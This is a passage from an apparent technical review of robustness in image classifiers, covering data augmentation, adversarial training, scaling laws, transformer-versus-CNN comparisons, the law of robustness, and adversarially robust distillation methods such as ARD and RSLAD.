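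To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues represented each transformation $t$ by a vector $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. They then defined the distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption as

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the scheme's augmentations and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a few relevant examples are enough. When the team trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of that noise.

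One study trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. The closer the augmentations came to a corruption, the better the network usually handled it. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6.

This meant that published gains on ImageNet-C might be partly due to which corruptions it happens to contain. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary model performed about equally well on both sets.

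| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

On the new corruptions, the advantage of Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix's fell from 8.9 to 5.3. Several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

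Augmentation therefore teaches a network more than the exact transformations shown, but the benefit shrinks as corruptions become less like those transformations. Broad schemes probably do better on unfamiliar corruptions because they are more likely to contain something similar. The failures that Geirhos and colleagues found would fit this account if salt-and-pepper and uniform noise are very different to a network, even though people find them similar.

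### From synthetic changes to natural shifts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) tested whether augmentation also helps with unmodified images. It introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through an image-to-image network, such as one built for image compression, while randomly damaging the network's weights and signals. This distorts the photograph but leaves it recognisable. The paper compared a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix to a ResNet-50 with standard training.

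Error on the renditions in ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. Error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed (7.9% and 8.0%), so higher in-distribution accuracy cannot explain the gain. Error also fell on a new set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

These results contradict the strongest reading of Taori and colleagues' finding that synthetic robustness mostly fails to predict natural robustness. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues explain the gain on renditions by arguing that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, which differs between a photograph and a painting, and that diverse augmentation makes texture a less reliable cue during training. DeepAugment worked about as well with untrained networks in place of its usual trained ones, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on anything the trained networks had learned about images.

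Augmentation helped much less when the shift was not mainly in texture. When a standard network trained on North American shopfronts was tested on French ones, which have different architectural styles, its error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix reduced the error on French shopfronts only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs with changed viewpoint, size, zoom or occlusion, OOD performance improved only about as much as ID performance predicted.

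Pretraining on relevant data can also reduce error far more than augmentation does. With a larger network, DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 47.9%, while pretraining on about a billion Instagram images reduced it to 24.2%. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so the latter improvement is probably another case of domain contamination. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, hardly helped, reducing a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

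### Augmentation chosen by the model's errors

Adversarial training is also a form of augmentation, but it generates the change to each image by attacking the current model. As the model learns to resist one set of changes, the attack finds others. This is the min-max objective in practice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

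The changes used in training come from a limited set, and resistance to them does not reliably extend to changes outside that set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply once attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

The kind of limit matters as well as its size. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the change to each colour value of every pixel, typically at 8/255. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single colour value by half the brightness range, about 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. The *RobustBench* leaderboard ranks models separately for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data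 on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that simple rotations and translations fool state-of-the-art classifiers. These changes can fall outside both limits because moving an object changes many pixels by large amounts.

Corruptions and natural shifts are even further from the perturbations used in adversarial training. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues' comparison included a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. The figures below measure error, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C score is relative to AlexNet, an older network that scores 100.

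| Test | Standard | Adversarial training | DeepAugment + AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9% | 46.2% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet-C (relative score) | 76.7 | 94.0 | 53.6 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 68.6% | 53.2% |

The adversarially trained model did worse overall than the standard one on every test. It improved on only two of the 15 corruptions, glass blur and pixelation, which rearrange or average nearby pixels. On fog, its error score rose from 66 to 118, worse than AlexNet's. Some of this loss reflects the model's poor accuracy on clean images, so a better adversarially trained model might lose less. On ImageNet-R, for instance, the gap between ID and OOD error shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, even though the model made more mistakes overall.

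The results on small images were milder. Across four architectures, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 27.2% but raised error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. It also halved how often predictions changed between neighbouring frames of gradually altered images, which is consistent with the gains Taori and colleagues found on video frames.

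Adversarial training can also change which features a model relies on. Suppose most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so that a classifier can use either the bird or the background. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a simplified version of this problem, with a second classifier trained on examples perturbed against a first. Perturbations can make the classifier rely more on the background if the background separates the classes more easily than the bird does, which lowers accuracy when birds appear against other backgrounds. They can have the opposite effect if the bird separates the classes more easily. When the data were only moderately biased, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced reliance on the background under a broad range of conditions. The evidence is limited to theory and synthetic data,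 but it suggests why adversarial training might help on one natural shift and hurt on another.

### Why adversarial robustness needs more data

Adversarial training generalises poorly from a small dataset, even to attacks within the perturbation limit used in training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that correctly classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images under attack. It correctly classified about 87% of clean test images but only 47% of attacked ones.

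They explained the gap with the same kind of toy model that accounts for the straight line between ID and OOD accuracy: two Gaussian clouds with centres $\pm\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. An attacker who may change each coordinate by $\epsilon$ moves every one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the classifier's margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so

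$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{robust}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right).$$

A classifier trained on few examples has an error in every weight. On clean inputs these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. For example, take 10,000 dimensions, a centre with every coordinate equal to 1 or −1, $\sigma=5$ and $\epsilon=1/4$. If the classifier's weights are one training example multiplied by its label, clean accuracy is above 99.9% but robust accuracy is only about 50%. Averaging ten examples raises both above 99.9%.

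The gap grows with the number of dimensions $d$. Schmidt and colleagues considered centres of length $\sqrt d$ and a spread of order $d^{1/4}$, for which one example is enough for good clean accuracy. Robust accuracy requires on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than chance under attack with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so too little data can also make a model fail under a worst-case distribution shift that is not tailored to that model.

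However, the amount of extra training data that robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second toy model, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, a classifier avoids the extra data requirement by first rounding each input coordinate back to one of these values. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve on them than on CIFAR-10.

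### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra examples do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), then tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images and used it to label 500,000 similar images from the web. Adversarial training on both sets gave 62.5% robust accuracy. TRADES, the method they built on, reached 55.4% without the extra images. Both figures come from PGD-style attacks. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 59.53% for the model trained on both sets.

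Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset produced a classifier with 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The added images improved robustness only when training also used the attack, whereas CLIP's robustness to natural shifts came mostly from its training images. The classifier that labelled the added images did not need to be robust itself. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones improved robust accuracy by at most one point.

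The additional images had to resemble the original ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.83 points, but using a million brought no further gain. As the selection grew, a smaller share of its images belonged to CIFAR-10's classes.

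Image generators offer a way around this shortage, since they can produce millions of CIFAR-like images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and modelled the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. $E$ is the loss that remains at any scale, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. Using these fits to divide computing power between model size and data, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, up from 71.07%. A model trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so adversarial training can work without using real photographs directly.

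The same fits predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited high-quality data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* still cited that plateau in 2025. Reaching human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs available in 2024.

Part of the remaining error comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them, some of which the attack had turned into clear pictures of something else. If people classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to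 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points.

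## Architecture and model size

If a network's design made it robust, developers could copy the design and skip the data collection, but they might be unable to transfer the robustness to a network with a different design. Architecture made no difference to CLIP's robustness. Its effect on ordinary classifiers has been harder to determine, and most of the debate has been about two families of network.

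### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters over an image. Its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which lets every patch draw information from every other patch. Around 2021, several groups reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks, and many researchers credited self-attention.

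In one early comparison, transformers classified 28.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, while a family of convolutional networks called BiT classified 6.5% correctly. But the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early studies often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test by training a ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and the transformer DeiT-S (22 million) for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. The models had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so any gap in their OOD accuracy is close to the difference in their effective robustness.

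The transformer's advantage in adversarial robustness disappeared when ResNet-50 used the same activation function. After adversarial training, the transformer, DeiT-S, had 40.3% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. The team then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. This change alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 40.3%, and the two networks tied at 35.5% under AutoAttack.

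Part of the gap remained on OOD images. Stylized-ImageNet, in the last column, removes texture cues from images but keeps their shapes. The ImageNet-C column gives relative error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
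| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

A better training recipe closed about a third of the gap between the ResNet-50 and the transformer on ImageNet-A, and just over half on the other two tests. Distillation did not close the rest, as the ResNet-50 student matched the transformer's ImageNet accuracy but not its OOD accuracy. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's robustness came from its architecture, but ordinary distillation between one pair of networks is limited evidence for that. ImageNet-A also exaggerates the gap because its images were selected using a ResNet-50's errors.

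Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected that forcing both families into one recipe damages at least one of them. They matched the pretraining data instead, using the larger ImageNet-21k, and let each network keep its own recipe. They also included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows many design and training choices from transformers but has no self-attention. Two pairs of networks from their study have nearly equal parameter counts:

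| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 88M | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87M | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 196M | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 195M | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |

ConvNeXt is ahead on most of these tests, though its higher ImageNet accuracy probably explains some of that. Pinto and colleagues declared no clear winner. Their appendix also shows how fragile such contests are: changing how images were prepared for one BiT network raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 11.0% to 26.9%, a bigger jump than the whole gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. (Its ImageNet accuracy rose by six points too.)

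They also tested whether self-attention stops a network from taking shortcuts. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. When they randomised the photographs at test time, almost every transformer and convolutional network still scored close to 100%, but randomising the digits cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The transformers, like the convolutional networks, had relied on the digits, which were easier to learn, and ignored the photographs.

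*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) likewise found that convolutional networks with a few borrowed design elements could match or beat transformers out of distribution. Transformers' remaining advantage is mostly over older ResNets. For instance, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared CLIP models of similar size and found that transformers generally withstood everyday image changes better than ResNets did. Self-attention itself probably doesn't explain this advantage. When Ponnock directly varied how redundant the attention patterns were across an image, effective robustness did not change accordingly.

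Differences within an architecture family can also be larger than differences between families. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP-style models trained on the same 12 million captioned images, using either transformers or Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence and keeps a running memory. One Mamba model averaged 34.8% over five ImageNet variants, and the best transformer averaged 33.2%. But almost all of the lead came from ImageNet-O, which other researchers use to test whether a model notices images from outside ImageNet's classes. On the other four variants, the two models averaged 31.6% and 31.5%, while the study's transformers ranged from 27.1% to 31.5%.

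### Architecture against data

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured both effects in one setting. They trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, then changed up to three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. A run counted as a success if the car completed 200 simulator steps, about seven seconds, without a crash or other event ending the run early.

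All the networks in the first comparison were trained on 14 recorded drives on rural roads on dry summer days. Average OOD success was 36.9% for a fully connected network (which has no built-in assumptions about image structure), 40.4% for a convolutional network and 57.2% for a transformer. The convolutional network and the transformer both succeeded every time in the training condition, but changing one factor reduced success to 40.9% for the convolutional network and 63.3% for the transformer.

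The study then varied the data while keeping the transformer:

| What changed | Average OOD success |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network to transformer, 14 summer drives | 40.4% → 57.2% |
| Spring drives to summer drives, 5 of each | 45.4% → 52.4% |
| 5 summer drives to 14 | 52.4% → 57.2% |
| Raw images to features from a large pretrained model | 57.2% → 84.0–88.5% |

Mallak and Maalouf attribute an 11.8-point gain to the larger number of drives, but that comparison also switches from spring to summer. With the season held fixed, the gain is 4.8 points.

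Architecture therefore mattered more than the driving data in this study, but the training sets compared here all came from rural roads in daylight. In a separate test with pretrained features, adding night drives raised success on urban summer days from 60.6% to 70.1%. The largest gain in the table came from DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which other developers had pretrained on huge image collections. The study can't separate the effect of those images from the effects of the pretraining method and the larger networks, but the result is consistent with the evidence that broad data matter most.

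In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found that the ranking of architectures reversed. They trained small networks to classify American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female, using all portraits up to a given year for training and portraits from later years for testing. "Decay" is the average accuracy in the last training year minus the average accuracy in later years.

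| Model | Last training year | Later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Large transformer | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 points |
| Small fully connected network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that networks with strong built-in assumptions about images fit details specific to their period, such as hairstyles, and so degrade fastest. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image a network is sensitive to, offer some support. The convolutional network was sensitive mainly to small regions around the eyes, while the fully connected network's sensitivity was spread over the whole frame.

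However, the convolutional network still had by far the highest accuracy on later years. Like any raw drop in accuracy, decay favors models that start with low accuracy. The bias is severe here because guessing scores 50%, so a network at 69% can lose only 19 points before it reaches chance. The convolutional network kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy, the fully connected one 63% and the transformer 56%.

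The training data also limited how well each architecture performed. When trained only on portraits from 1905, every architecture family averaged between 45% and 50% accuracy on later years, no better than guessing. With a training cutoff of 1944, convolutional networks averaged 80.3% and transformers 70.7%. The transformers probably did worse because they had fewer than 38,000 small images from which to learn the spatial structure that is built into convolutional networks. For classifying scientific abstracts by subject, all the architectures used the same pretrained word representations, and each family's accuracy fell by only about three points over time.

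### Building in what data would teach

Architecture can replace some training data when designers know which changes a model should handle. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a version of ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns. Rotating the input by 90° rearranges this network's internal features in a fixed way, so it doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, it beat ordinary ConvNeXt by 10.3 points on average, with a sixth of the parameters. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the images lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points.

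The advantage shrank as the training set grew. For $N$ training images, the fitted gain in percentage points was

$$\Delta = 52.74 - 9.72\,\log_{10} N,$$

which gives about 14 points at 10,000 images, 4 points at 100,000 and zero at roughly 267,000. After both networks had been through ImageNet pretraining, the equivariant one was 2.8 points worse.

It also did better on three natural shifts, by 15.3, 2.3 and 1.5 points. But it gained 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 points on the corresponding original datasets, so Hölzl and colleagues seem to have improved accuracy in general, with little sign of extra effective robustness.

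### The law of robustness

Larger networks do better under adversarial training, as the scaling fits of Bartoldson and colleagues showed. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that may explain why. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

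A small constant guarantees that a small perturbation has a small effect. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's mean squared error on those examples is below the noise level by at least $\epsilon$, then with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

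Suppose there are $n$ = 10,000 examples in $d$ = 100 dimensions, and $\epsilon/\sigma$ and the hidden constants are all 1. With 10,000 parameters, roughly enough to fit the points at all, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the output by 1 somewhere. Lowering the bound to 1 takes $nd$ = 1,000,000 parameters, so fitting the points smoothly takes $d$ times as many parameters as fitting alone.

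The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. In high dimensions, such a function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so the probability that it fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

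The theorem needs noisy labels, because a small smooth model might fit noiseless ones perfectly. It also assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. Finally, it assumes isoperimetry, a concentration property that holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres, among other distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed this last assumption, but its bound, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, loses the factor of $d$. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, kept the original rate under a weaker concentration condition and, separately, for examples that depend on one another.

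Bubeck and Sellke stress that applying the law to real images takes some guesswork. For the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, they guess an effective dimension of 15 to 150, far below the 784 pixels, and so predict that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robustly trained networks had in 2021.

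Under the law, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers (2023) in which random features models stayed non-robust however large they became. Across real vision models, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and robustness. The law does not cover models whose training stops before they fit the noise, and it does not predict accuracy on new images under attack. It has little bearing on natural shifts, because they are not small perturbations.

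Transferring robustness by distillation still requires a large enough student. Bubeck and Sellke show that deriving a small network from a larger one improves the small network's bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the larger one's size. A student that fits noisy data this closely still needs enough parameters of its own to do so smoothly, and in practice small students also cannot learn some training examples robustly.

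## Distilling adversarial robustness: ARD, RSLAD and their variants

Adversarial training works worst on small networks, which are often the only ones that phones and other cheap devices can run. Researchers have therefore tried to train one large robust network, the teacher, and pass its robustness to small student networks by distillation. In the simplest version, the student trains only on ordinary images, so any robustness it acquires must come from the teacher's outputs.

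### Distillation on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues' 38.2% robust accuracy from clean images alone depended on the choice of teacher. They distilled several CIFAR-10 teachers into the same student, a MobileNetV2 with about 2.3 million parameters, and tested it with 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image.

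| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |

The two teachers with standard adversarial training are almost equally robust, but the ResNet-18's student gained most of its teacher's robustness and the WideResNet's student hardly any. On clean images, the ResNet-18's student was about as accurate as its teacher, which scored 76.5%. The WideResNet's student was eight points more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have been copying the teacher closely. The WideResNet's predictions on its training images were probably so confident that its soft labels contained little beyond the true labels.

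Mixing true labels into the loss had a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels 1% of the weight, the student distilled from the ResNet-18 had higher clean accuracy, at 82.9%, but its robust accuracy fell to 28.4%. At 5%, clean accuracy was 91.6% and robust accuracy was 9.7%.

Clean distillation has difficulty transferring robustness because it constrains the student's outputs only at the training images, while robustness also depends on the outputs around them. A student can therefore match its teacher on every training image and still differ from it on slightly altered versions. More training points help a little. Adding flipped and cropped copies of the images raised the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18's student from 32.1% to 38.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a WideResNet with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%.

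The zeros in the first row repeat the failure of defensive distillation, which Papernot and co-workers proposed in 2016. Their method distills an ordinary network at high temperature into a second network of the same design. The second network resisted one type of attack, but only because it masked the gradients that the attack followed, and Carlini and Wagner soon broke it with stronger attacks. Neither network had been trained on adversarial examples, so the first had no robustness to transfer to the second.

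### Adversarially robust distillation

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) extends the matching to the neighbourhood of each image. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack the student. Starting from a training image $x$ with label $y$, ten steps of PGD look for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the student as wrong as possible.
2. Run the teacher on the clean image $x$ and take its soft label.
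3. Update the student so that its output on the attacked image $x+\delta$ moves towards that soft label.

Write $s$ and $t$ for the probabilities that the student and the teacher give, with a superscript for the temperature $T$. The student then minimises the average of

$$\lambda T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s^{T}(x+\delta),\,t^{T}(x)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,s(x)\big),\qquad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,s(x+\delta)\big).$$

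This is the ordinary distillation loss with an attacked image as the student's input, except that the two arguments in the KL term are swapped. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\lambda=1$, which removes the true label from the loss, although the attack still uses it.

Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. An attack has pushed the student to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The distillation term is

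$$0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.7}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.2}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.19,$$

while standard adversarial training would use the cross-entropy on the label "cat", $-\ln 0.4\approx 0.92$. The important difference is where each loss stops pushing. The distillation term reaches zero when the student gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At that point the cross-entropy is still 0.36, and it would keep driving the probability of "cat" towards 1. ARD therefore trains the student to be only as confident on the attacked image as the teacher is on the clean one, which is probably an easier target for a small network.

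With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 38.2% from clean distillation and 44.5% for the teacher itself. MobileNetV2 already beat this teacher with adversarial training alone, reaching 46.9%, so ARD accounts for only part of the student's lead. Switching to the TRADES WideResNet, a teacher 12 points more robust than the ResNet-18, raised the student's accuracy only to 50.4%. ARD also worked on CIFAR-100, where clean distillation had failed. The student scored 27.6%, close to its teacher's 28.4% and well above the 22.8% it got from adversarial training alone.

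In self-distillation, the teacher and student share the same architecture. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, and robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 51.2%. In later tests with AutoAttack, both starting from better-trained networks, one group measured a gain of 1.4 points from self-distillation with ARD and another measured a loss of 1.1 points. Some of the original gain was probably due to the weaker starting network.

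### RSLAD: soft labels in the attack as well

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, compared the losses of several methods and noticed a pattern. The more a method relied on a robust model's soft labels instead of the true labels, the more robust the resulting network tended to be. Even TRADES fits the pattern, because it uses the network's own clean predictions as soft labels for attacked images. ARD still uses the true label to steer the attack, and also in the loss when $\lambda$ is below 1. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), removes the true label everywhere. With $x'$ for the attacked image, the methods compare as follows:

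| Method | The attack maximises | The network minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x'))$ |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{KL}(s(x'), s(x))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s(x'), s(x))$ |
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x'))$ | $(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x)) + \lambda T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(s^T(x'), t^T(x))$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(s(x'), t(x))$ | $(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(s(x), t(x)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s(x'), t(x))$ |

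In RSLAD, the attack searches near $x$ for the point where the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's prediction on the clean image, whether or not the student misclassifies that point. The student then learns to match that teacher prediction on both the clean and the attacked image. The temperature stays at 1.

Zi and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack:

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
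|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.8% | 46.3% | 21.8% |
| TRADES | 49.2% | 47.2% | 23.9% |
| ARD | 49.2% | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| RSLAD | 51.5% | 50.2% | 26.7% |
| The teacher itself | 53.1% | 53.1% | 30.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 distilled with ARD from a large robust teacher was no more robust than one trained with TRADES and no teacher. RSLAD did better, though it trained for longer. When ARD trained for the same 300 epochs as RSLAD, it reached 49.7% robust accuracy. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's raised this to 50.4%, and replacing only the loss raised it to 49.9%. Replacing both raised it to 51.5%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, so it seems to matter that the attack and the loss have the same target.

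Goldblum and colleagues had already tried and rejected similar changes. They found that attacking through the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, and that adding a distillation term on clean images sharply reduced robust accuracy. They tested the changes one at a time and generally used a temperature of 30, which may explain the disagreement. RSLAD's lead also depends on the set-up. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD for 200 epochs and with other teachers. RSLAD scored 48.5% and 48.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly below TRADES at 49.2%, but it beat TRADES on CIFAR-100, with 27.8% against 25.0%.

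### Unreliable teachers, moving targets and second teachers

ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's prediction on a clean image as the student's target throughout a neighbourhood of that image. This assumes that the prediction is a good target everywhere in the neighbourhood, an assumption that several later methods relax.

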